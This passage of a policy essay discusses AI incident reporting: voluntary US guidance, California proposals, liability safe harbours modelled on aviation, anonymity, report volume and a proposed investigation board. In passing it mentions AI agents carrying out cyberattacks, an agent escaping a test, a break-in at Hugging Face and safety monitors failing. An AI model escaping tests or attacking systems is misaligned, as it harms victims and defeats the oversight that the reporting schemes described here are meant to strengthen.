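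Under these definitions, the visa applications would almost certainly be a control incident, although they harmed nobody and fell outside California's law. The agencies ask companies to share incidents and near misses with special centres at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so it could do for them what NASA does for pilots. The arrangement would still lack the FAA's part, because voluntary guidance cannot protect a company from a fine or a lawsuit.

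The White House has been more forceful but less specific. In October its AI task force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, calling this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no penalty or means of checking compliance had been described. The task force later put a defence official in charge of designing a process. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the next milestones the task force agreed with companies, which concerned auditors, board committees and internal controls.

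#### Candour and liability

The case for protecting companies that report failures is that they often know about them before anyone else can. In Buie-Moltz (2026), *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide weaknesses if reporting automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that neither of two public incident databases offered any incentive to report.

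The fear of liability is reasonable. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate, and Hoefer points out that this information would be just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to write down less.

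Aviation's limited waiver of penalties is a better model than either a general amnesty or no protection at all. The objection to a general amnesty is that a company could escape responsibility by filing a report, leaving its victims without compensation. If an AI scheme copied the limits on the FAA's waiver, a company could report an agent that its safeguards stopped just in time without being fined for an honest mistake. Victims could still sue, and the waiver would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it harmed someone else, or any risk that the company had knowingly accepted.

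GovAI recommends piloting such a safe harbour. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder version for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The code of practice currently provides only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The FAA's arrangement also covers individuals, so a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. The US agencies' practices are addressed to organisations, which can decide not to report. A scheme for engineers and testers might reveal more, especially since some former OpenAI staff believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. California's expert panel has proposed extending the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. That would help people prepared to accuse their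 employer, but most near misses are not scandals, and an engineer may only want to report that a monitor failed overnight.

#### Secrecy

Confidential reports help others only if somebody passes on the lessons. California may share reports with the federal government and some state bodies, but LawAI notes that it may not warn another developer whose models could fail in the same way. The airline made the same mistake in 1974 when it warned only its own pilots.

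Anonymity will also be harder to preserve than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can usually hide who made a mistake by removing the name, airline and date. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so if a public report described an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test, competitors and journalists could probably guess the company. A regulator could delay publication or combine several cases, but either would make the report less useful to engineers.

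#### Volume

The opposite worry is that wider reporting duties would produce more reports than anyone could read. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small error rate in a chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and gave a dangerous answer in one in a million, that would make 36,500 reports a year, more than a third of the number NASA receives from all US aviation. At a rate of one in 100,000, the total would be 365,000.

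This is a strong argument against reporting every wrong answer individually, but a weak one against reporting near misses in tests of advanced agents, which should be much rarer. Developers could also send regular summaries of common failures and separate reports of new or serious ones. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. For urgent events, they suggest a simple notice first and a full account once the company has dealt with the problem.

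LawAI wants California to require reports of near misses and of anything else a developer believes is important to public safety. The second requirement gives honest companies a clear standard, since they know what they believe. It would be hard to enforce against a company that claimed it hadn't thought an incident was important.

### An investigation board for AI

No government body investigates AI incidents of all kinds the way the NTSB investigates air crashes. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Senator Edward Markey's bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations comes closest to the aviation model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the five-member board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it could not regulate. It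 would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, as NASA does for aviation.

An investigator like METR currently sees only what the company agrees to show. With subpoena power, the board could ask for the test instructions, interview engineers the company had not chosen, and compare incidents at different companies. But Markey's bill covers major cybersecurity incidents, so the board would probably not examine a wrong medical diagnosis or a hiring tool that rejects women. GovAI's proposal to investigate all sufficiently serious incidents and near misses is broader, though somebody would still have to decide what is serious enough.

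Companies could object that public findings would expose trade secrets or help attackers. A board could address most of these concerns by withholding technical details until the companies had fixed the weakness. Finding investigators may be harder, for the same reasons that independent auditors are scarce. The NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers, but its own staff write the conclusions. An AI board would need enough experts of its own to do the same.

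The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require incident reports within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers do not require harm. Tam wrote in *United States* in late November that no federal proposal for mandatory incident reporting had become law.

California may move sooner. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the expert panel recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom wants lawmakers to pass his draft legislation within 30 days, before he leaves office.

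The panel's report also proposes letting state officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. That office already receives the incident reports, so if it had overlooked a warning in one of them, it would have to investigate its own mistake. Congress tried to avoid this conflict of interest in aviation by separating the NTSB from the regulators.
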